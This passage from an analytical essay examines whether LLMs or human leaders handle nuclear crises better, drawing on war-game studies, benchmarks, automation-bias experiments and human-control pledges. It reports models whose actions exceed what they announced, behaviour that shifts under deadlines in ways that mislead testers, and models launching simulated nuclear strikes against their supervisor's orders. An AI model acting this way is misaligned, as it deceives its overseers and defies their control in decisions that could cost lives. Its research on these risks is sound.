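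The reply refuted the general's claim to special experience, but it did not show that Enthoven's own plans were better. Leaders and AI both have to rely on something other than experience of nuclear war, and the important question is whose substitute is worse.

### When people can trust their experience

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent years on opposite sides of a debate about intuition. Kahneman had documented its errors, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgments were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for what the person notices to help predict what happens next, and the person has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders, nurses and chess players can meet both conditions, but people who pick shares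 or predict politics years ahead usually cannot.

Nuclear crises meet neither condition. The same signal, such as bombers going on alert, can come before an attack, an exercise or a retreat. A president may face one serious nuclear crisis in a lifetime, and sees the results only of the option chosen. Kennedy never found out what would have followed an air strike on Cuba. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can feel just as confident when their intuition has no sound basis, so a leader's certainty is weak evidence that a decision is right.

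Some parts of a crisis are more predictable than the crisis as a whole. Petrov's distrust of the new satellites drew on ordinary experience with equipment, on which engineers get plenty of feedback. His expectation that a real attack would be larger came from reasoning rather than practised skill.

Where intuition is unreliable, people can still reason slowly, as Kennedy's advisers did, though a missile warning leaves little time for it. They could also use simple statistical formulas, which Kahneman and Klein note often beat experts in irregular environments, partly because a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. But building a formula requires similar past cases. An LLM can give advice without them, but it usually lacks a formula's consistency because it picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the next time.

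### Twenty-one simulated crises

Researchers cannot stage a real nuclear crisis, so some have put LLMs in charge of invented countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had pairs of LLMs play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

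The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, a smaller army and a cautious leader. The other had 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader known for dramatic gestures. The seven scenarios gave different causes for the crisis, such as a dispute that allies were watching or a report that the enemy was about to strike first.

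Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including whether its opponent's past announcements had matched its actions.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move and gave its level of confidence.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both sides' actions together and adjusted their territory and forces.

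The program could also cause accidents. Whenever a side chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. Only that side learned that the more severe action was an accident.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action had a number, hidden from the models, that the program used to work out who gained territory.

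| Number | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Sending all forces back to where they started |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, a demonstration explosion, threats against the enemy's forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 to 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
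| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities |

At least one side reached the nuclear part of the scale in every game. In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne counts as the use of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. In 76 per cent, at least one reached 850 or above, and three games ended in an attack on cities. The 95 per cent figure may slightly overstate actual strikes, because it includes threats to destroy cities, which score at least 850 even if no weapon has exploded.

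In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight concessions, not even the symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they started, which happened 45 times. When one model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

The models differed a good deal in how they played:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or above | Actions that matched its announcement |
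|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |

When stakes were low, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched what it had announced. Once the crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record every turn but did not adjust to it.

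GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Nine games had no deadline and could continue for up to 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint, kept to it and lost ground. The highest escalation level it reached in a typical game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. In one game with a deadline, it was behind on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

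GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against other models, and all six of its wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If deadlines had made no difference and the wins had fallen at random, this would have happened about 3 per cent of the time. The jump from 175 to 900 is more convincing than the win rate, because it reflects the model's own choices and does not depend on how well its opponents played.

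The opponents' mistakes in these games resemble the problem that Scharre and Messmer fear in real systems. In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On turn 19 Gemini therefore expected a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes. Its behaviour over the first 18 turns, under one set of conditions, was a poor guide to what it did on turn 19. In another game Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still forecast only another threat. A tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have made the same mistake, and would probably have judged GPT-5.2 the safest of the three models.

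### Why the models escalated

Payne's rules help explain the results. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear strikes damaged both sides' forces, but the scoring did not count dead civilians. A side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded more. A player trying to win would therefore have had little reason to concede, so the absence of concessions is weaker evidence about the models than it first appears.

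The deadline scenarios also had more frightening stories. In one, the leaders read that whichever side hesitated would face annihilation, and in another that all options had to be considered because the alternative was the destruction of their country. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of these stories. The rules cannot fully explain the models' behavior, however, since all three played under the same rules and behaved differently.

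The accidents in the games only made actions more severe. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical essay on an online forum, there were 46 accidents in the 21 games, and they caused two of the three attacks on cities. GPT-5.2 had chosen levels 725 and 950 in those two games, and the program raised both to 1000. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real accidents can also make an attack less severe, for instance if a crew fails to receive an order or a missile does not leave its silo.

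In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI models escalate because of the goals they are given. The two work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They had AI players run two nuclear states with a long-standing border dispute, and let the players set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again in a second version that gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, that side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

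League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the free choice of moves made their results differ from Payne's. They propose varying the two factors separately in a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario.

Even if goals turn out to be the cause, this would not be very reassuring. A government asking an AI for advice in a crisis would normally state its goal, and military staffs often present leaders with a list of options. League and Dawson's third version, with its explicit goal, is therefore closer to how people would use such a system than the two versions that stayed peaceful.

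Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public statements will overestimate that willingness. On this account, models have plenty of material about nuclear crises, but it is skewed toward threats and resolve.

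Models can also follow a precedent that no longer fits. League and Dawson ran a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. They think the models were reciting history instead of reasoning about the situation. An AI adviser might likewise treat a new confrontation as a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis because so much of its training text is about that crisis.

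Leaders also rely on precedents. In 1956 Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, compared Egypt's president with the dictators of the 1930s and took Britain into a disastrous attempt to seize the Suez Canal. Eden made the comparison openly, so his colleagues could argue with him about it. But a model that follows a precedent from its training data may not mention it in the reasons it gives.

### Answers to single questions

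A very different kind of test produces much lower figures. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight LLMs what a government should do in each. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Half the scenarios concern escalation, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

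In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that favoured threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers favoured threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

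The models often contradicted themselves, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. That figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would repeat it five times in a row on only 44 per cent of questions (0.85⁵). More seriously, on 24 per cent of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who received one answer could not tell from it that another run might have produced a very different one.

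Consistency alone would not make a model safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, with all five answers agreeing on 72 per cent of questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when North Korea had to decide and 10 per cent when the United States did. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since states have different nuclear policies and a good adviser should take them into account. In a smaller check in which models could reject all the listed options, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The models were therefore using governments' statements as a kind of precedent. But if Panda and Reddie are right that governments exaggerate in public, a model could follow a state's declared policy and still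 misjudge what its leaders would do.

Payne's 95 per cent and the benchmark's 8 to 23 per cent measure different things, so they are compatible. Payne's figure is the share of whole games in which either side reached a certain level at least once, while the benchmark's is the share of single answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching 450 or above, 96 per cent of games would include at least one such move (1 − 0.9³¹). The forum essay reports that even the most aggressive model reached that level in at most 11 per cent of its moves, which is consistent with this estimate. The moves were not independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely, but a small risk on each decision can still become a large one over a long crisis.

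Compounding the chance of nuclear use over many moves does not explain the whole difference. If the chance per move were 2 per cent, the upper limit for nuclear use in the benchmark, only about 47 per cent of games would involve nuclear use. Payne's models also had an opponent that responded to their moves, a territorial score and, in some games, a deadline. The benchmark's models answered a question and were not shown what happened next.

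*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a third test of GPT-5.2. The model and eight others each had to decide the last move of an imaginary board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent varied whether the model's side was losing, level or already winning.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it went nuclear |
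|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or above in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against an opponent who could not retaliate | Launched in every run in English |

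GPT-5.2 has no single rate of "choosing nuclear war" across these tests. A real crisis would differ from all of them, and nobody knows which one it would resemble most.

### Making a model more cautious

The best-known early experiment on this subject appears in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Five LLMs, all since replaced by newer ones, each ran eight invented countries for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The worst was a version of GPT-4 not trained on human feedback, a method in which developers reward the answers that people rate highly.

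Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment to see whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They deliberately used a small model with little safety training. They first lowered its "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, from 1 to almost 0. This cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. In another version, they left the temperature at 1 and asked the model to write down some de-escalation strategies before it acted. This cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions, of which there had been about six across ten runs under the original settings.

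Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a few words can make a model much more restrained, so a few different words might make the same model more aggressive. A staff officer who wanted the president to see stronger options could get them without technical skill. Models also do not always follow instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on twelve later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

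Language can also affect whether a model launches. In Touchent's game, when the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English but only 17 per cent in Japanese. When it was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the question in English and told the model to reason in one language or the other. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. In its Japanese reasoning, the model often mentioned moral consequences and lost lives, neither of which was in the question.

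Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on the victims, so models reasoning in Japanese draw on different associations. This would fit Panda and Reddie's explanation, though Touchent could not inspect the training data. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language.

This happens to people too. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Albert Costa and colleagues asked volunteers whether they would push one man off a bridge to save five others. About 20 per cent said yes in their native language, and 33 per cent in a foreign one. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much larger, but the model was answering different questions.

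None of these experiments can show that the more cautious answer was the better one. Elbaum and Panter measured how far the simulated countries escalated, not whether they achieved their aims. A model that always recommended concessions would score very well on that measure, but an enemy who knew this could keep making demands. For the same reason, readers could disagree about whether GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games was wise.

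### How people do in such games

Very few researchers have given models and people the same crisis, which they would have to do to learn whether missing precedents hurt models more than people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so nobody knows whether five experts, or one expert asked five times, would agree more often than the models did. Payne did not have people play his game either.

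Max Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people and AI models in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). More than a hundred national-security experts played through a crisis between the United States and China in teams, and LLMs simulated the same teams. The game had no nuclear options. People and models broadly agreed on many of the choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The simulated players also behaved much the same whatever personalities the researchers gave them, even extreme ones such as "pacifist", so they failed to reproduce the range of temperaments that a government is likely to contain. These models are now several generations old, however, and the newer models Payne tested did play in clearly different styles.

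People behaved very differently across Cold War games. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American war games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and experts who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But in Proud Prophet, a large Pentagon game in 1983, limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, half a billion people died in the simulated war. Human players, like models, seem sensitive to the plans and objectives they start with.

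Payne offers two explanations for why his models crossed the nuclear threshold so readily when no leader has done so since 1945. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or people may be less restrained than they seem, because history contains only crises that ended without nuclear use. Players in human war games are not afraid of dying either, so it is hard to tell from the games which explanation is right. If the difference is fear, an AI adviser would lack an important restraint that does not come from precedents, and more training data might not supply it.

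People have one advantage that does not depend on fear. Fifteen advisers draw on different careers, and when they disagree, their reasons are often worth hearing. When fifteen runs of one model disagree, much of the variation comes from chance, and all the runs share whatever bias the model has. League and Dawson point out that running a biased model a thousand times gives a very precise measure of the wrong answer. Asking several different models would help, though models trained on many of the same texts may share biases.

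Models have a different advantage in that researchers can study them far more thoroughly than people. Researchers could not ask a president the same 9,514 questions five times, or test how he or she would decide in Japanese. Some faults that look peculiar to AI may therefore also exist, unmeasured, in people. The experiments so far give good reasons not to trust an LLM's advice in a nuclear crisis, but they do not establish that a lack of precedents harms models more than it harms people.

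### Puzzles and forecasts

In January 2025 Scharre warned that AI fails when it encounters something outside its training data. ARC-AGI-3 tests a version of this with small, unfamiliar computer games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the test in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5 per cent. In July the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30 per cent for that model. In September its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

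The claim that AI cannot adapt to anything new is therefore no longer tenable. Scharre's worry about nuclear crises needs a narrower basis, which the same results help to provide. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around it, but 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. How well a model handles new situations can thus depend heavily on the system around it, and a good score in one setup may not carry over to another.

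Forecasting contests are closer to politics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test, people and models give probabilities for real events before anyone knows the outcome. Their forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. In October 2025 the institute put the best human forecasters at about 0.08 and the best LLM at about 0.10. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a contest with more than 500 entrants. Models may well have improved since then.

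These results weaken the idea that AI can only repeat the past. But a contest of this kind hardly tests the forecasts that matter most in a nuclear crisis, because a forecaster could ignore every rare disaster and still finish near the top. If the true chance of a nuclear attack is 2 per cent and a forecaster says zero, the forecaster's Brier score on that question worsens on average by only 0.0004 (0.02²), a fiftieth of the gap between the best people and the best model.

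Neither test has an opponent like the one in a crisis, where an enemy government would try to shape an AI adviser's conclusions. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay fixed while the player learns them, and most questions in a forecasting contest concern events that the forecasts don't affect. If the enemy government knew which model the adviser was built on and could get a copy, it could privately test thousands of deceptions on the copy and use the one that worked best. It could not do this with a president, who can't be copied.

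A player in ARC-AGI-3 can also make a mistake, see what happened and restart the level, and a forecaster can make up for one bad answer over the next hundred questions. Leaders in a nuclear crisis may learn from small moves, as Kennedy did from the blockade, but not from a mistaken launch.

Finally, both tests can be scored against a clear result. The ARC Prize Foundation can see whether a player finished the game, and the organizers of a forecasting contest can wait to see what happens. For a nuclear crisis, testers would have to decide for themselves what counts as good advice. They could give a model the evidence that Kennedy had on 16 October 1962 and see whether it recommended a blockade. But if it did, they could not easily tell whether it had reasoned its way to that advice or remembered what Kennedy did and how the crisis ended.

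## Whether a human in the loop can deliberate

The comparison between AI and people would matter less if people were certain to make the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists promises of some form of human control over nuclear weapons from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states: China, France, Russia, Britain, the United States, India and Pakistan. It lists none from Israel or North Korea.

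### What the promises cover

People or machines inform a leader, the leader decides, and the forces carry out the order. The main promises cover different parts of this process. Two come from national reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Statement | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
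| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Yes, for all "critical" actions | Implied | Yes, for all "critical" actions |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Not mentioned | Implied | Yes, through "positive human actions" |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Not specified | Human judgment has a "decisive role" | Not specified |

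Biden and Xi made the narrowest promise because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still allow an AI to write the threat assessment, choose the options and transmit the order. A president who used Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode might even claim to have kept the promise, because the president would have chosen every response beforehand.

That claim would be harder to make under section 1638, because a launch without human approval would involve no "positive human action" at the time. But Congress only declared a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring such action.

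The two American promises that cover informing a decision also differ slightly. In 2022 the three Western governments promised human control of "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. In 2026 the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but did not mention critical actions. An officer who simply read out a machine's assessment might satisfy the 2026 wording, while the 2022 wording would arguably also require people to control the important steps in producing the assessment.

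Russia's promise is so general that the Soviet Perimeter system would probably meet it, since leaders would switch the system on and officers in a bunker would send the launch order. In December 2024 Russia opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

Russia has a point about definitions. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. One government may take "human control" to mean a person in the loop, while another may accept a person on the loop. According to Su and colleagues, China uses the term NC3 mainly for command and control software, while the American definition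 includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and managing forces. The two countries could therefore agree to the same sentence about AI in NC3 and apply it to different equipment.

The Arms Control Association reported that in July 2026 the major nuclear-armed states were not holding any active talks on how to put the principle into practice.

### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first voted on the subject on 1 December 2025. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

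The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

The Assembly asked for human control over whole NC3 systems, which went well beyond what Biden and Xi had promised. But Britain and France had already promised human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, so the breadth of the demand does not fully explain their votes.

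The American position is easier to trace on a second resolution, about military AI in general. The United States supported a similar text in 2024, when the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, but voted against the resolution in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The Trump administration repeated the human-in-the-loop promise six months later, so it seems to object more to international rules than to the principle.

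Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following autumn. On 19 October 2026 India told the Assembly that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a December conference to review the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which took effect in January 2021, 75 states that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons fully under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported in Telugu.

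### How people come to rely on a machine

None of these governments has promised that the person in the loop will have enough time to think, or any information that the AI has not already processed. American officers already rely on AI for some of their information. The head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps analyse and interpret large amounts of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this statement and warns that greater speed could weaken human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them.

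Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead an officer to miss an attack because the system raised no alarm, or to act on an alarm that other evidence contradicts.

The bias often results from reasonable behaviour. Checking takes effort, and if a system is nearly always right, nearly every check confirms what it reported. Officers who have checked a thousand correct outputs may look less carefully at the next one, and they get little practice at finding mistakes. A research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016) found that people made more errors from this bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a warning system more reliable could therefore make its remaining mistakes more dangerous.

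Fear of blame may also discourage officers from overruling a warning system. An officer who passes on a false alarm can blame the system, but one who dismisses a warning of a real attack is responsible for the mistake.

### One minute and 45 seconds

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, tested automation bias in a setting much like Petrov's. The 113 volunteers judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.

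Some volunteers saw only the indicators. The others also saw a risk assessment that Tao had prepared but presented as the work of an LLM trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, the volunteers learned whether North Korea had launched. One of the AI-aided groups saw reasonable assessments every time, while the other saw one obvious mistake, a report of high risk in a low-risk crisis.

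In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a nuclear strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with no earlier mistake | 31.4% |
| AI with one earlier mistake | 9.1% |

The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean that 3, 11 and 4 people launched. With numbers this small, the true effect of the reliable-looking AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence of an effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

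The volunteers had little reason to trust the AI so much. Under the formula used earlier for crisis advisers, an AI that gives four correct answers in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. Even if the 67 per cent chance of attack were accurate, it would be a weak reason to strike first. In the earlier calculation, the threshold for striking first was about 95 per cent if most of a country's forces would survive an attack.

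The experiment has other limits, which Tao acknowledges. Sixty-eight per cent of the volunteers reported no relevant expertise, and none faced real consequences. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the volunteers may have been deferring to any confident adviser, human or machine. Real leaders might check more carefully because the stakes are so high, but they would also be under more stress, and their officers might have used the system successfully for years.

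The group that had seen the AI fail did about as well as the group that had no AI, which suggests that training with deliberate failures could help. But the final test included only a false warning. If the indicators had looked harmless and the AI had been right, they might have ignored it. The training may have taught them to judge the AI's advice better, or simply to distrust it.

Tao gave the same task to two LLMs that are now several generations old, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable-looking AI, GPT-4 launched in 40 per cent of runs and GPT-3.5 in 90 per cent. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation described the indicators as high-risk and did not mention the advice. If one model's output fed into another in a warning centre, officers might think that two systems had independently reached the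 same conclusion when one had only followed the other.

### Whether training helps

Military officers may be less prone to automation bias than volunteers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, some of it wrong, and could change their answer.

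In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, members of the public switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets.

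The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. This is close to what a military would want, because the cadets responded to evidence of reliability.

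Kahn and colleagues cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and had done better in the practice rounds, though neither factor statistically explained the gap. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became popular, and the cadets took it in 2025. In an earlier analysis of the full public survey, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) suggested that a little knowledge of AI can be worse than none. People with the least experience tended to be wary of it, those with slightly more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

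Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as widespread "algorithm aversion". The figure may be too high because the analysis seems to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI, and so had nothing to reject. It covers 1,592 trials for the public, almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind (7,020 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 1,580).

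A cadet who identifies aircraft for a few minutes is in a very different position from an officer who has watched a reliable warning screen for two years. The cadets also gave their own answers before they saw the advice, whereas Tao's volunteers saw the indicators and the AI's assessment together. Recording an answer first may make people less willing to abandon it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

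### Patriot, the *Vincennes* and Minab

The best-known military cases of automation bias come from the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

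In 2003, a U.S. Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that their computer had mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. A British inquiry published in 2004 found that the computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal had probably also failed. A human approved the launch, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

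On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile, and headquarters ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The officers thought they were only preparing to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A nuclear command system with several modes could create the same confusion, and nobody could recall the missile once it launched.

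People can also do harm by rejecting a machine's output. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and that the crew substituted their own wrong judgment under extreme stress. The Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship as an attacker would. The crew expected an attack because the *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and their fear shaped how they read the screen.

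In both years the crews had only minutes to decide and believed that waiting could kill them. A president might be in the same position after a missile warning. The crews' decisions don't show that people generally trust machines too much or too little.

The part AI played in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is much less clear. In the war with Iran, American forces made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. But its use in the war does not show that it selected the school, or that an officer trusted it too much. Old or mistaken intelligence can lead to the same error with or without AI, so Minab is not yet evidence of automation bias.

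AI systems such as Maven can reduce the number of people who might object to a decision. In earlier use, an Army unit of about 20 people working with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. That leaves far fewer people who might know that a building on the target list is a school.

### Presidents in virtual reality

A president might struggle to deliberate even without AI. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, in which the player is a president who learns that nuclear missiles are heading for the United States and has 15 minutes to respond. According to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute, IFSH, players choose between retaliatory strikes that would kill 5 to 45 million people.

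Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. In a summary on the website of Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they write that the results call into question whether any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making during a nuclear attack, that is, assess the costs, benefits and consequences of using nuclear weapons.

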